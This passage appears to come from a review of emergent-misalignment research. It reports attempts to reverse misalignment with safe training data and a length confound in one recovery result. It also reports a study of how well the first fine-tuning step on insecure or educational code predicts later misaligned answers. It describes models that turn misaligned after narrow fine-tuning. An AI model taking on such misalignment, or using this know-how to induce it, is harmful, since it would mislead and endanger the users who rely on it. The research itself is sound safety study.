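Attempts to reverse the effect have also had mixed results. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated misalignment with 35 steps of training on secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw a similar recovery after only 40 examples of safe financial advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. Sudden turns in the path of the LoRA weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently match changes in behaviour.

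Nadaf tested the updates most directly, by calculating the first step of fine-tuning and measuring how much it would raise the probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. In 69% of 75 groups of prompts, insecure code had a slightly larger effect than the same code paired with an educational request. The size of the first step's effect on each group also predicted how much that group would shift over 375 steps, with a correlation of almost 0.8, but mostly because answers to some prompts are easier to shift than others, whatever the training data.

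The first training step poorly predicted which kinds of data would lead to more misaligned answers. The gradient from ordinary, harmless chat pointed more strongly towards misaligned answers than the gradient from insecure code. After the full 375 steps, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time, the reverse of the order predicted from the first step.
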